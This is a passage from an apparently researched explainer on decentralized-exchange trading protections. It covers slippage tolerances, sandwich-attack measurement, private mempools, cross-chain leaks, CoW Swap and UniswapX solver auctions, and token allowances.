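Over the whole month, 8,705 swaps failed because of the tolerance and cost their senders $79,457 in network fees, less than 0.5% of the losses from attacks. Unlike Heimbach and Wattenhofer, the study doesn't count the worse price traders may have got on a second attempt, or the trades they gave up on. It also gives only a monthly total for failures, so readers can't tell whether they became more common after the change.

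The researchers think an even lower floor might work, because 81% of successful Uniswap swaps had no slippage. But that figure excludes swaps that failed because the price had moved too far, so it may overstate how often swaps with a tight tolerance would succeed.

Liu was a research fellow at Uniswap Labs in 2024, the year the researchers presented the study at a conference. This is a possible conflict of interest, since the study assesses a Uniswap feature favourably, but the published tables are detailed enough to check the main calculations.

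### The automatic setting now

Uniswap still calculates the tolerance from the network fee and the size of the swap, but its pages give different lower limits. An undated help page gives a range of 0.5% to 5%, while *What is Slippage?* (2025) gives the range as "usually between 0.1% and 5%", which matches the 2023 formula.

The difference matters for most sizable swaps. With a floor of 0.5%, a $10,000 swap could lose $50 to an attacker instead of $10. With that floor, every swap above $800 would get the old fixed default when the network fee is $4, as would every swap above $80 when the fee is 40 cents. Traders can check which percentage the app has chosen by opening the swap details before signing.

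Uniswap also offers the automatic tolerance to developers who build swaps into their own applications. According to Uniswap's *Get a quote*, it is available for swaps through v2, v3 and v4 pools but not through UniswapX, a separate system in which other parties compete to fill the trader's order. Since 4 October 2026, Uniswap has rejected quote requests that neither give a tolerance nor ask for the automatic one. Uniswap's *Enforcement of Slippage Validation* (2026) explains that developers or their users should choose the setting explicitly, because a hidden default might not be what they want. A developer can still choose one setting for all of an application's users without asking them.

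Six weeks earlier, Uniswap had loosened another rule, its service's 20% cap on tolerances for swaps through pools. *Removal of API AMM slippageTolerance Cap* (2026) raises the limit to 100% and leaves it to each application to set a lower one. Requests above the old cap often returned a message that no quotes were available. Uniswap was right that this misled developers, but a clearer message would have solved that problem. At 100%, the trader may have no minimum output, depending on how the software converts the percentage.

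For traders who set their own tolerance, Uniswap suggests limits looser than the attack threshold. Its guide *How to Minimize Slippage on Your Swaps* (2025) suggests that someone buying a new token with 1 ETH from a pool holding only $50,000 might allow 1% or more. If ETH is worth $2,500, an attacker could take about $25 and would pay at most $8 in network fees in the two cheaper cases above, so a 1% tolerance makes the swap worth attacking. With a tighter limit, the swap might fail repeatedly if many people are trading the token, as nearly 10% of PEPE swaps did in its first weeks. There may be no tolerance that avoids both problems in this case.

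The second example is a $100,000 swap between two dollar tokens in a pool of more than $10 million. Uniswap suggests a tolerance of 0.05%, which allows a loss of up to $50. The automatic setting's minimum is 0.1%, twice as much, so a trader who follows the advice is better protected than one who leaves the tolerance on automatic.

### What traders understand of the setting

The default would matter less if most traders knew how to choose a tolerance. *Impact and User Perception of Sandwich Attacks in the DeFi Ecosystem* (Wang, Zuest et al., 2022) combined transaction data with interviews and found that many users didn't know about sandwich attacks, let alone how to prevent them. It attributed this to a lack of technical background and too few warnings from the exchanges.

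In a later poster, Wang and colleagues report on interviews with 15 people, five insiders and ten ordinary users. The interviewees found it hard to tell whether anyone had attacked them, and they were surprisingly tolerant of the attacks. Some thought the attacks taught individuals to pay attention to security and pushed the community to build better products.

Fifteen interviews are too few to show how common these views are, and the published summaries don't report whether the interviewees understood the tolerance setting. But people who have never heard of sandwich attacks have little reason to lower their tolerance. They are more likely to notice a failed swap, which the app reports, than a loss to an attacker, which looks like a successful swap. People who learn only from what they see will therefore tend to raise their tolerance over time, and large traders will lose the most as a result.

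Warnings can push traders toward worse tolerances if they ignore the size of the swap. Heimbach and Wattenhofer found that Uniswap's interface warned people swapping $10 or $100 about front-running at tolerances where an attack couldn't have made a profit. When someone swapped $10,000 at the tolerance the researchers' algorithm recommended, the interface warned that the swap might fail and suggested raising the tolerance.

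A percentage tolerance also doesn't show how much money is at stake. A tolerance of 0.5% puts 50 cents at risk on a $100 swap and $500 on a $100,000 swap. If the interface showed the dollar amount next to the cost of an attack, a trader who didn't know the formula could still see whether the swap was worth attacking.

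## Private submission, and how many sandwich attacks remain

A trader can also keep the swap out of the public mempool, so that searchers don't see it before it executes. This helps most with large swaps, for which there may be no tolerance tight enough to deter attackers and still loose enough for the swap to succeed. But the trader then has to trust everyone who handles the swap before it is included in a block.

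### Who sees a private swap

Wallets send signed transactions to a server called a remote procedure call (RPC) endpoint. An ordinary endpoint shares the transaction with the rest of the network, which puts it in the mempool, while a private endpoint sends it only to block builders. The swap's minimum output and deadline are the same with either endpoint.

Most Ethereum traders, or the wallets acting for them, now submit their trades privately. *When Frontrunning is Alchemy* puts the private share at 85% of trades on decentralized exchanges and 95% of their volume. By these figures, the average public swap is less than a third the size of the average private one.

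Builders can read the transactions they receive, and the trader depends on their promise not to exploit or publish them. The operator of the endpoint and the application that prepared the swap also see it.

Some endpoints add an order-flow auction, which shows the swap to searchers before it executes. A large swap moves the pool's price away from other markets, and searchers bid for the right to trade on the price difference right after it. The trader gets part of the winning bid as a rebate. The auction rejects bids that would place a trade ahead of the swap, but the trader also has to trust the auction's operator and the searchers.

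Heimbach and colleagues describe how these services limit the risk. MEV-Share, run by Flashbots, lets users choose which details searchers see. MEVBlocker withholds sensitive details and mixes real swaps with decoys. Blink shows the full transaction, but only to searchers it has approved.

In data collected from January to August 2023, Adams and colleagues found that private submission "effectively" eliminated adversarial slippage in the two pools they studied, though they warned that this might change.

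### The fall in reported losses

EigenPhi recorded over 95,000 sandwich attacks and about $60 million in losses from November 2024 to October 2025. The amount extracted each month fell from nearly $10 million to about $2.5 million. The average attacker profited by just over $3.

The $60 million in losses and the 95,000 attacks don't fit together well. Together they imply a loss of more than $600 per attack, but the fees and profits that Mizrach and Yoshida reported for October 2024 suggest a loss nearer $100. At that rate, losing $60 million in a year would take about 600,000 attacks, or 50,000 a month. *When Frontrunning is Alchemy* gives total and average profits from EigenPhi's own dashboard, which imply about 62,000 attacks in 30 days around March 2026. The 95,000 attacks are therefore probably a sample or a narrower category.

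Competing searchers give most of their proceeds to builders, so the low average profit doesn't show that the attacks do little harm. An attacker could earn $3 whether the victim lost $20 or $600.

Private submission may explain part of the fall in losses, because attackers have less to take if large swaps leave the public mempool. But the 85% and 95% shares describe a single period, so they can't show whether private submission grew as losses fell. The attacks also drive people to private endpoints. Heimbach and colleagues report that *Sandwiched and Silent* found that 40% of victims switched within 60 days.

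Calmer markets, tighter tolerances, or a shift towards signed orders, which other parties compete to fill, would also reduce losses. Falling network fees make small swaps worth attacking, which can raise the number of attacks while lowering the average loss. Without data that separate these causes, nobody can say how much of the fall in losses is due to private submission.

Data errors may also explain some of the reported $7.5 million fall in monthly extraction. The dashboard overstated profits by $4.7 million in the 30 days that *When Frontrunning is Alchemy* examined, and similar errors in late 2024 could account for much of the fall.

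### Why the counts disagree

The $4.7 million error comes from the three attacks on rarely traded tokens mentioned earlier. In the largest, the dashboard showed a profit of $2.36 million, although the two victims together lost at most $113. In its last trade, the bot paid 50 cents for a ten-billionth of a COW token, which implied a price of about $5 billion per token. The dashboard applied this price to the 0.000473 COW the bot still held.

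In another of the three, the bot spent 270 ETH on a token and sold nearly all of it after the victim's $4 swap. The dashboard apparently left out the sale and counted about $545,000 as profit, but the bot had gained 19 cents and some tokens that would be hard to sell.

After correcting for these three attacks, *When Frontrunning is Alchemy* puts the average loss per attacked trade at $22 instead of $98. Total losses come to about $3.70 for every $100,000 traded on Ethereum's decentralized exchanges, but the rate differs greatly between public and private swaps. If nearly all the losses were on the 5% of volume in the public mempool, public traders lost about $74 per $100,000. Other errors may remain, since the post checked only the three largest attacks.

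Sandwich attacks can also be misidentified, because a bot that trades thousands of times a day will sometimes produce the same pattern by accident. Gogol and colleagues found 54,527 such patterns on five rollups with private mempools between January and September 2025, nearly 51,000 of them on Base. They concluded that about 95% were economically inconsistent with a sandwich attack.

One of their tests compares the sizes of the two outer trades, since an attacker should sell roughly what they bought. The sizes were within 10% of each other in only 14.3% of the patterns on Base and 24.6% on Arbitrum. About 15% of all patterns pass this test, so the 95% figure must also depend on other checks. The estimated median result after costs was a loss on every rollup, from $0.44 on ZKsync to $2.23 on Base.

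Gogol and colleagues also expected the first trade to grow with the victim's swap, and they treat the weak correlation between the two as evidence against real attacks. This test is less convincing because the victim's tolerance usually limits the attack, and the size of the first trade then depends mainly on that tolerance and the depth of the pool. In that case, a real attacker would spend almost the same amount on attacking a $1,000 swap as on a $2,000 one.

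Heimbach and colleagues avoid most accidental matches by counting only persistent attackers. To be counted, a bot must have at least 100 apparent sandwiches, make a gain before fees in most of them, and devote at least a quarter of its swaps to them. For the nine months that Gogol and colleagues studied, this method finds only about 240 attacks on Base, all by one bot and each spread over several blocks. Gogol and colleagues looked for patterns within a single block, so they would have missed all of them. Both groups still found that sandwich attacks on rollups were rare.

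The strict rule misses attackers who are active only occasionally. Gaps in public mempool records lead to overcounting attacks on private swaps, because a public swap missing from the records looks private. Heimbach and colleagues think this partly explains why *Sandwiched and Silent* found more attacks on private swaps than they did. Some of its 2,932 victims may have used the public mempool.

### Measuring slippage instead of attacks

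Adams and colleagues avoid much of this uncertainty by measuring slippage directly. They compare the execution price with the quote, so they can calculate the loss without finding an attacker or valuing the attacker's tokens. They need a rule for identifying attacks only to split the loss into adversarial and collision slippage.

This method requires the original quotes, which few people outside the company running the interface can see. Adams and colleagues therefore propose a second measure, reordering slippage, which needs only public blockchain data. It compares the price a trader got with the average price they would have got if the trades in that block had executed in random order.

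For the swap of 10 X in the pool of 100 X and 100 Y, with a 1% tolerance and no pool fees, the attacker's first trade raises the victim's price from 1.100 to 1.111 X per Y. The victim's average price across the six possible orders of the three trades is almost exactly 1.100. The reordering slippage is therefore about 1%, the same as the loss the attacker caused.

A block can show reordering slippage without an attack, for instance when an arbitrageur trades right after a swap. The measure also misses an attack whose first trade was in an earlier block. Comparing the swap's result with the quote would catch that attack if the trader got the quote before the attacker's first trade.

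### Attacks on protected swaps

Heimbach and colleagues found attacks on protected swaps on four of the six blockchains they studied from July 2023 to June 2026:

| Blockchain | Whom or what the trader relies on | Attacks | Bots | Gain before fees | Gain after fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solana | the validators due to propose the next blocks | 28.0 million | 8,631 | $383.4 million | $345.2 million |
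| Tron | processing in order of arrival | 38,567 | 12 | $901,069 | $642,542 |
| Ethereum | builders, and often an order-flow auction | 30,607 | 7 | $622,358 | $254,566 |
| Base | one operator that orders transactions | 1,889 | 4 | $3,031 | $2,416 |
| Arbitrum | one operator that orders transactions | 0 | 0 | none | none |
| Monad | the validators due to propose the next blocks | 0 | 0 | none | none |

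The zeros don't prove that a design is safe. Arbitrum's protection is similar to Base's, and Monad's is similar to Solana's, so attackers may not have exploited these networks yet. Monad had also been running for only about seven months.

On Ethereum, private submission still greatly reduces the risk of a sandwich attack. Attacks on privately submitted swaps averaged about 850 a month over the three years, while EigenPhi's dashboard implies roughly 62,000 attacks of all kinds in 30 days of 2026. Since 85% of trades are private, a public swap seems more than a hundred times as likely to be attacked. This estimate is rough because the two sources count attacks differently, and public swaps may involve riskier tokens.

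The researchers first suspected the builders, who see every private swap, but the attacks weren't clearly concentrated in any builder's blocks. They then checked records from four order-flow auctions and found 62.7% of the victims' swaps there. Searchers could therefore have seen information about these swaps before execution, but this doesn't show that the attacker got it from an auction. A fair test would also need the percentage of unattacked private swaps that appear in the same records.

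Sending the same swap to several private services may also make it less private. MEV-Share and MEVBlocker hide different details, so a searcher who sees a swap in both can learn some of the hidden details. Among the victims in the auction records, 28.3% appeared in both services.

Many of these victims had little chance of a rebate. When the attacker's first trade was in the same block as the victim's swap, Heimbach and colleagues could rule out a profitable trade after the swap for 62.1% of victims, usually because no other suitable pool existed. They found a direct trade worth more than its network fees for only 1.5%. Showing most of these swaps to searchers therefore exposed traders to attack for almost no benefit, and the researchers suggest that auctions withhold such swaps.

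A private swap can also become public by accident. Ethereum occasionally discards a block that arrived too late, after other computers have seen its contents. The discarded blocks in the study exposed 56,730 private swaps, and attackers sandwiched 2,875 of them, about 5%, when the swaps executed in a later block. The transactions were still valid, so the traders' original limits still applied.

Solana accounts for nearly all the attacks and profits in the study. Until March 2024, a company called Jito let searchers see some pending transactions. Attacks exceeded 100,000 a day shortly before it closed this service. The Solana Foundation and two large staking services later withdrew support from validators they suspected of helping attackers. The attacks then spread over several blocks and continued at about 20,000 a day.

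The victims are now concentrated among users of a few trading applications. One of them, Axiom, has accounted for more than 37% of victims since the spring of 2025, at least 13 times its share of swaps. Axiom had turned on Jito's front-running protection for 98.5% of its users' attacked swaps, but the protection applies only to transactions that reach the validator through Jito's bundles. Axiom's users may also trade riskier tokens, so the figures don't show that Axiom leaked their swaps.

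### How much a private mempool may reveal

These leaks often reveal only part of a swap. Lin, Li and Lai (2026), in *How Much Must a Private Mempool Hide?*, calculate how much an attacker can learn about a swap's size before an attack is certain to be profitable. They assume a constant product pool without fees and an attacker who knows the swap's direction and slippage tolerance but only a range for its size.

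The attacker must keep the first trade small enough that the victim's swap doesn't revert. The smallest swap the victim might be making sets the limit, because the same first trade reduces a small swap's output by a larger percentage. In the 100/100 pool, a first trade of 0.528 X reduces the output of a 10 X swap by 1% and that of a 1 X swap by 1.04%. With a 1% tolerance, the larger swap would succeed and the smaller one would revert.

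If L is the smallest size consistent with the leak, x the pool's reserve of the token the victim sells, and s the tolerance, the attacker's guaranteed profit before costs is

s·L(x + L) / (x + s·L)

This is the earlier formula for a fully visible swap, with L in place of the actual size. If c is the cost of the attack, it makes a profit at every possible size only when L is greater than

(−(x − c) + √((x − c)² + 4cx/s)) / 2

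For a large pool, this threshold is close to c/s. Heimbach and Wattenhofer's rule for a safe tolerance, s < 2b/d, gives the same limit if the attack costs two network fees.

In the paper's example, the pool holds 1,000,000 tokens, the tolerance is 2%, and the attack costs 100 tokens, which gives a threshold of about 4,976 tokens. A private service could reveal that a swap is between 3,000 and 50,000 tokens without guaranteeing an attacker a profit, but revealing that it is at least 6,000 would guarantee one. The upper end of the range does not affect the guarantee.

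The threshold changes with the tolerance and the cost of the attack:

| Cost of the attack | Tolerance 0.1% | Tolerance 0.5% | Tolerance 1% | Tolerance 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 91,620 | 19,620 | 9,900 | 4,976 |
| 10 tokens | 9,900 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 1 token | 1,000 | 200 | 100 | 50 |

Traders who set tight slippage tolerances are safer when information leaks. Private submission services have to hide more when network fees are lower. Hiding each swap completely may not be enough if everyone knows that a service's users make only large swaps.

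The threshold rules out only guaranteed profits, and an attacker may accept a profit on average. Suppose the attacker in the example knows nothing about a particular swap except that one in five is for 50,000 tokens. A first trade of about 10,150 tokens would not make a swap of any size revert. The attack would earn about 1,024 tokens before costs when the swap is for 50,000, so it would earn at least 205 on average, twice its cost. A service that meets the paper's condition can therefore still expose its users to profitable attacks.

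Hiding the direction of a swap gives stronger protection, because the attacker's first trade moves the pool's price one way and so can't worsen it for both a buyer and a seller. But the attacker may be able to guess the direction from past behaviour, as with the predictable traders on Base. Heimbach and colleagues found that three of those traders' accounts had sold similar amounts of WETH about every two minutes, more than 230 times in total.

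### Swaps that start on another blockchain

A swap between two blockchains can reveal its terms before it reaches any private endpoint. The trader deposits tokens with a bridge, a service that connects the two chains, and other computers then carry out the swap on the destination chain. Some bridges publish the instructions for those computers on the first chain. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) show in *The Walls Have Ears* that these instructions can include the pool, the amount and the minimum output.

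One study covered 4.77 million transactions on two bridges, Symbiosis and deBridge, from late 2022 to April 2026. For 95% of transactions, the second step happened within 100 seconds on Symbiosis and within 35 seconds on deBridge. This delay gives attackers enough time to trade in the pool before the victim's swap arrives.

The researchers found 19,390 possible attacks with a total profit of $558,069, or 1.75% of $31.9 million in trading volume. They call the $31.9 million the total bridged volume, but the two bridges have carried more than $33 billion, so the figure probably covers only the swaps that attackers may have targeted.

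Submitting a swap privately on the destination chain doesn't protect it once the source chain has revealed its terms. In 79.6% of the 1,461 possible attacks on swaps arriving on Ethereum, the victim's swap was submitted privately there. Private submission may even help the attackers by keeping out rivals who watch only Ethereum's public mempool.

The true number of attacks may be much lower. Li and colleagues count two opposite trades as an attack if they come from the same account or go to the same contract, their amounts are within 10% of each other, and the second comes no more than 100 blocks after the victim's swap. They acknowledge that ordinary trading can produce this pattern by coincidence. They don't require repeated attacks, and only seven of the 2,241 personal accounts they flagged had 100 or more flagged attacks. The percentage returns were also spread roughly evenly around zero,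 which would be surprising if most of these trades were successful attacks.

As a remedy, Li and colleagues suggest that bridges choose the pool and route only when the swap reaches the destination chain. This would make an attack riskier, but the public instructions would still reveal the two tokens and the amount. For a common pair such as USDC and WETH, an attacker could often guess the pool. The bridge would also have to keep the minimum output the trader approved, because a new minimum based on the pool's price on arrival would give no protection.

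### What the minimum output still does

The minimum output works the same way whether or not anyone has seen the swap, because the exchange's contract checks it during execution. Li and colleagues show that the minimum also limits attacks on swaps between blockchains. The attacker's profit can't be much more than the amount sold multiplied by the tolerance, however early they learn about the swap. The limit becomes looser if the market moves in the trader's favour while the bridge processes the swap, as it does for any other pending swap.

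Suppose a trader sends a $10,000 swap privately, and one such swap in 1,000 leaks to an attacker. With a 0.5% tolerance, the trader loses at most $50 when a swap leaks, which averages to at most 5 cents per swap. With a 5% tolerance, those limits rise to $500 and 50 cents. With no minimum output, an attacker with enough money could take nearly the whole $10,000, which makes the average loss almost $10 per swap.

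A trader who has good reason to trust a private endpoint can therefore accept a somewhat looser tolerance to avoid failed swaps. But the trader can't measure the chance of a leak, which can change quickly. Attacks on private Ethereum swaps averaged 59 a day in the more recent of two active periods, but the weekly average reached 698 a day in April 2026. A private swap still needs a minimum output because the price can move before it executes, even if nobody attacks it.

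## Signed orders and token allowances

A swap through a router commits the trader to a route and a minimum output. With a signed order, the trader instead signs a message stating what they will give and the least they will accept in return, and solvers compete to fill it by any route. The winning solver sends the transaction and pays the network fee, which it recovers through the price. If no solver can meet the terms, the trader keeps the tokens and pays nothing, whereas a trader whose swap reverts still pays the network fee.

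Signed orders also change who loses to a sandwich attack. A solver that promises the trader 9.05 Y has to deliver 9.05 Y, even if a searcher attacks the solver's own trade in the pool. But a solver that expects an attack will promise less, so CoW Protocol's *Intents* slightly overstates the protection when it concludes that users are "never exposed to MEV bots".

### A CoW Swap order

CoW Swap is an exchange that runs on CoW Protocol, a system that collects signed orders and settles them in batches. CoW Protocol's *GPv2Settlement*, the reference page for the contract that settles them, lists the fields of an order. For the familiar sale of 10 X with a 0.5% tolerance, the main ones would be:

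| Field | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| `sellAmount` | the amount to sell | 10 X |
| `buyAmount` | the smallest amount the trader accepts | 9.0208 Y |
| `validTo` | the time until which the order is valid | 30 minutes after signing |
| `kind` | whether the trader has fixed the amount sold or the amount bought | sell |
| `partiallyFillable` | whether a solver may fill only part of the order | false |
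| `receiver` | the account that receives the output | the trader's own |

The settlement contract checks that the trader signed the order, that the order has not expired or already been filled, and that the price is at least as good as the signed one. These checks replace the router's tests of the minimum output and the deadline.

The minimum still comes from a quote and a tolerance. CoW Protocol's *How Intents Are Formed* explains that the software subtracts the estimated network fee, the protocol's fee and any application fee, then applies the tolerance to what is left. In the guide's sample response, a sale of 0.1 token is quoted at 191,179,999 units after the network and protocol fees. With no application fee and a 0.5% tolerance, the signed minimum would be about 190,224,000 units. The trader gets at least this much after all fees, unlike a trader whose application takes its fee after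 the Universal Router has checked the minimum. But a poor quote still produces a poor minimum, as a CoW Swap order in March 2026 showed.

CoW Protocol's *What is solving?* defines an order as the set of trades the trader would accept. Let A be the full amount for sale, a the amount a solver actually sells, r the amount the trader receives, and π the limit price in tokens sold per token bought. For a sale, the trader accepts any trade in which

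r ≥ a/π

A fill-or-kill order requires a to be 0 or A, while a partially fillable order allows any a from 0 to A. In the example, π is 10/9.0208, or about 1.109 X per Y, so if the order is partially fillable, a solver could sell 4 X for as little as 3.608 Y.

The limit price includes the price impact of selling all 10 X, but selling only 4 X moves the pool less. The original pool would pay 3.835 Y for 4 X, so the limit allows the trader to lose almost 6% on this part of the order, even though they chose a 0.5% tolerance.

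An unfilled order goes into the next auction and remains valid until `validTo`, so its limit can become outdated, as it can in a pending swap. The trader can cancel the order by calling the contract's `invalidateOrder` function, which costs a network fee.

CoW Protocol's *Core* guarantees that an order cannot trade again once a solver has filled it, with one exception. If a trader signs a partially fillable order with both amounts set to zero, the order has no total to use up, so a solver could execute it repeatedly and collect its fee each time until the account ran out of the token. CoW Protocol advises against ever signing an order with either amount set to zero.

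### How solvers compete in a batch

Solvers receive the open orders and propose solutions, which are lists of trades with exact amounts. Two traders with opposite orders can trade directly and avoid the pool's fee, but *Execution Welfare Across Solver-based DEXes* (Yuminaga, Chen and Sui, 2025) cites research that found such matches negligible. So most of the benefit has to come from solvers finding a better route or selling from their own holdings.

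CoW Protocol scores each solution by its surplus, the amount the trader gets above the limit, plus the fees it brings in. It discards solutions that treat some traders unfairly and picks the combination of the rest with the highest total score. Because surplus is measured from the limit price, solvers win by giving traders more of the difference between the limit and the market price.

However, surplus is a poor measure of how well the trader did. If a solver delivers 9.05 Y in the example, the surplus is 0.029 Y. If the trader had chosen a 5% tolerance, the same 9.05 Y would count as a surplus of 0.437 Y. Either way, the trader got less than the quote of 9.066 Y. CoW Protocol's *Definitions* uses a separate term, quote deviation, for the difference from the quote.

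The trader may not get the best price a solver could offer. Suppose solver A can return $30 above the limit on a $10,000 order and solver B can return $24. CoW Protocol's *Solver rewards* defines the winner's reward as the total score minus the score the auction would have had without the winner. If A promises the full $30, its reward is $6. If A promises only $26, it keeps $4 of the surplus and its reward drops to $2, so it still gains $6. Under this rule alone, A has no reason to keep any of the surplus.

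But CoW Protocol caps the reward. On Ethereum, the cap is half the protocol's fee from the winner's trades. With a fee of 0.02%, the protocol earns $2 from the order, so the reward can't exceed $1. A then gains $6 if it promises $25 and only $1 if it promises $30. If A knows roughly what B will offer, the trader should expect about $25. A post on CoW Protocol's forum, *How penalties affect bidding of solvers*, describes the same effect, in which a small cap turns a second-price auction, where bidders can safely offer their best, into a first-price auction, where they try to beat the next bidder by as little as possible.

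In this example, the price depends mostly on the second-best solver. Without B, A could promise $1 and keep $29, and the trader would get little more than the limit.

CoW Protocol's *Solver competition rules* also require solvers to match or beat the prices available on a list of well-known exchanges. CoW Protocol's staff enforce this rule, not the contract. They monitor settlements, and a solver that breaks the rule must repay the trader within 72 hours or risk losing its deposit. The rule gives the trader a reference price that doesn't depend on their own quote, but the trader has to rely on staff to notice a violation after the trade.

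### Winners that fail to deliver

A solver wins by making a promise and sends the transaction afterwards. If the market moves against the solver in between, it may prefer not to keep the promise.

CoW Protocol charges a penalty for this, capped at 0.01% of the order's value for most pairs on Ethereum and never more than $20. On the $10,000 order, A pays at most $1. If the market moves 0.2% against A before settlement, delivering costs A $20 more than expected, so paying the penalty is cheaper. If the market moves in A's favor, A delivers the promised amount and keeps the gain.

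The trader has again given away a brief free option. They keep the tokens and the order enters the next auction, but the market has just moved against them. A higher penalty would make delivery more reliable, but solvers would offer worse prices to cover the risk. CoW Protocol says it sets the caps so that solvers will usually deliver, given how far prices tend to move during the wait.

Since 30 June 2026, reliability has also affected solvers' pay through a weekly bonus. The bonus depends on the surplus each solver offers, multiplied by its success rate, which is the share of its wins that it settles in time. A solver that wins the same order four times and settles it only on the fourth has a success rate of 25%.

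### A UniswapX order

UniswapX, Uniswap's system for signed orders, uses a falling-price auction. The trader signs an order whose required output starts high and falls over time. Solvers, which Uniswap calls fillers, compete to fill the order, and the first to do so must deliver the amount required at that moment.

Uniswap lists a start amount, an end amount, and the times at which the fall begins and ends among the order's fields. OpenZeppelin (2023) describes the fall as linear. For a sale with a fixed input, the required output at time t is therefore

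required output = start − (start − end) × (t − t₀)/(t₁ − t₀)

where t₀ is the time at which the fall begins and t₁ the time at which it ends.

Suppose a trader sells 1 WETH. The required output is 2,510 USDC at 12:00:00 and falls to 2,485 USDC at 12:01:00. After 24 seconds, it is 2,510 − 25 × 24/60, or 2,500 USDC. The last column shows the profit of a solver who can get 2,503 USDC for the WETH after network fees:

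| Time of the block | Required output | Solver's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00:00 | 2,510 USDC | −7 USDC |
| 12:00:12 | 2,505 USDC | −2 USDC |
| 12:00:24 | 2,500 USDC | 3 USDC |
| 12:00:36 | 2,495 USDC | 8 USDC |
| 12:00:48 | 2,490 USDC | 13 USDC |
| 12:01:00 | 2,485 USDC | 18 USDC |

The solver would like to wait for the 18 USDC. But if another solver can get 2,501 USDC, it will fill the order at 12:00:24 for a profit of 1 USDC. So the first solver has to act then too, and the trader gets 15 USDC more than the end amount. Without a competitor, the solver can wait until 12:01:00 and leave the trader with 2,485 USDC.

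Even with strong competition, the solver keeps a small profit because the required output falls by 5 USDC between blocks. No solver can profitably fill the order at 2,505 USDC, and once the requirement falls to 2,500 USDC in the next block, none has to pay more than that. Solvers trying to fill the order in the same block can outbid each other only by paying the block builder. The drop per block is smaller on blockchains with shorter intervals between blocks. On those networks, UniswapX measures the fall in blocks instead of seconds, according to Uniswap's *Auction Types*.

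Uniswap's *Create a gasless order* explains that the order expires if nobody fills it before its price stops falling. UniswapX is also unsuitable for very small trades, because the solver has to recover the network fee. Uniswap's service for developers doesn't offer UniswapX when that fee would be 20% or more of the trade's value.

### Why the spread can exceed the tolerance

The gap between the start and end amounts in a UniswapX quote is sometimes wider than the tolerance the developer set. According to Uniswap Labs, the tolerance covers only the part below the market price. UniswapX may start the auction above the market price to see whether a solver will pay more.

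In the example, suppose the market price is 2,500 USDC and the tolerance is 0.6%. The end amount is then 2,485 USDC. The auction starts at 2,510 USDC, 10 USDC above the market price, so the spread is 25 USDC, or 1% of the market price. The worst result the trader has accepted is still 0.6% below the market price, as they chose. A trader who judges the order by its spread rather than its end amount would overestimate its risk.

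### Exclusive periods

Before the open auction, UniswapX requests prices from solvers and can give the solver with the best price a short exclusive period, during which the required output stays at the start amount. Yuminaga and colleagues describe two rounds of requests, one for estimates before the trader signs and one for firm prices afterwards.

In Uniswap's example, another solver can still take the order during the exclusive period by delivering 0.25% more. With a start amount of 2,510 USDC, it would have to pay about 2,516.28 USDC. A solver willing to pay only 2,514 USDC can't take the order, so the trader doesn't receive the extra 4 USDC.

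Uniswap argues that the trader is "never worse off". This is true relative to the exclusive solver's price, but an open contest at that moment could have produced a better one. The exclusive period may still help traders overall, since a solver with a good chance of getting the order can afford to quote a better price.

If the exclusive solver doesn't fill the order within its period, the order opens to everyone and the required output starts to fall. Like CoW Swap's winner, the solver is more likely to decline when the market has moved against it, so the trader tends to enter the open auction at a bad time. UniswapX's second version shortened the wait between quote and fill, which makes the option to decline less valuable to the solver. Uniswap says this allows solvers to quote narrower spreads.

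### How much of the room traders get back

*RediSwap* (2024), which proposes its own exchange design, argues that UniswapX solvers have reason to fill orders at the limit price without looking for the best result, whereas CoW Swap solvers must offer the best solution to win. It is true that a UniswapX solver never needs to pay more than the required output. But that output starts high and falls until a solver takes the order, so the result depends on how many solvers are watching and how good their prices are.

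There were few solvers in the early years. *An Analysis of Intent-Based Markets* (2024) found that the top three handled about 79% of UniswapX's daily volume. Yuminaga and colleagues later put the share of two solvers at over 90%. On CoW Swap, the largest solver had a 25% share and the next five had about 10% each.

Yuminaga and colleagues also compared what traders received with what the largest Uniswap v2 or v3 pool for the pair would have paid at the start of the same block, after network fees. The trades ran from August 2023 to February 2024. For USDC and WETH, all the solver-based exchanges they studied beat the v2 pool, but only CoW Swap consistently beat the v3 pool. On the larger trades, CoW Swap's advantage over v3 was more than 0.2%, while UniswapX's was between zero and 0.1%. For PEPE, whose liquidity was mostly in v2, solvers did much better than the v3 pool but hardly better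 than the v2 pool.

These results probably overstate the solvers' performance, because the comparison uses a single pool. A trader using an ordinary router could have chosen the better pool or split the order between several.

Zhang (2026), in *Incentives and Market Structure in Intent-Based Exchanges*, gives more recent figures. CoW Swap had about 22 active solvers before and after a change on 8 December 2025 that tied the cap on their rewards to the protocol's revenue. The largest solver's share of trading value rose from about 30% to 40%. Zhang also measures concentration by summing the squared market shares. On CoW Swap, this index rose from 0.176 to 0.241, which is like going from nearly six equal solvers to about four. On UniswapX, it rose from 0.365 to 0.522 in late December, equivalent to fewer than two equal solvers.

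Almost all of the overall increase in concentration on CoW Swap came from one company, Rizzolver. Without Rizzolver, concentration still fell for small orders and rose for orders above $100,000. Zhang attributes this to the new rewards, which pay more for large orders and so favour solvers with large holdings of their own.

Zhang found no change in the average price traders received, but the test could reliably detect only changes of about 0.07% or more, which is $70 on a $100,000 order. The average could also hide worse prices on large orders, where competition seems to have weakened. Competition can return most of the difference between the quote and the limit to the trader, but only the limit guarantees a minimum price, so it still matters with signed orders, especially large ones.

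### Two permissions called approval

A signed order or a swap can't move tokens unless the trader has also given a contract permission to take them. Wallets usually call this step "approve". People also speak of approving a swap, but the two permissions limit different things.

Most tokens on Ethereum follow the ERC-20 standard. Before a first swap, the trader calls the token contract's `approve` function with the address of another contract and an amount. The named contract can then call `transferFrom` to move up to that amount out of the trader's account. This standing permission is called a token allowance.

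| | Limits of a swap or order | Token allowance |
|---|---|---|
| What it limits | how little the trader may receive for the tokens | how many tokens a contract may take |
| Who enforces it | the exchange's contract | the token's contract |
| When it ends | at execution or at the deadline | when the contract uses it up or the trader changes it |

The token's contract doesn't check whether the holder receives anything in return. Suppose a trader holds 500 X, gives a router an unlimited allowance, and swaps 10 X with a minimum of 9.0208 Y. The minimum protects the price of only those 10 X. After the swap, the allowance still covers the other 490 X and any X the trader acquires later. Only the router's code prevents it from taking these tokens, so the trader could lose all their X if that code has a flaw.

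Many traders accept this risk because an unlimited allowance spares them a transaction and a network fee before each later swap. *Penny Wise and Pound Foolish* (2022) found that about 60% of approval transactions on Ethereum were for unlimited amounts, and that 2.9 million of 4.9 million users had granted at least one unlimited approval. Uniswap v2 accounted for 35% of the approval transactions, and 94% of those were unlimited.

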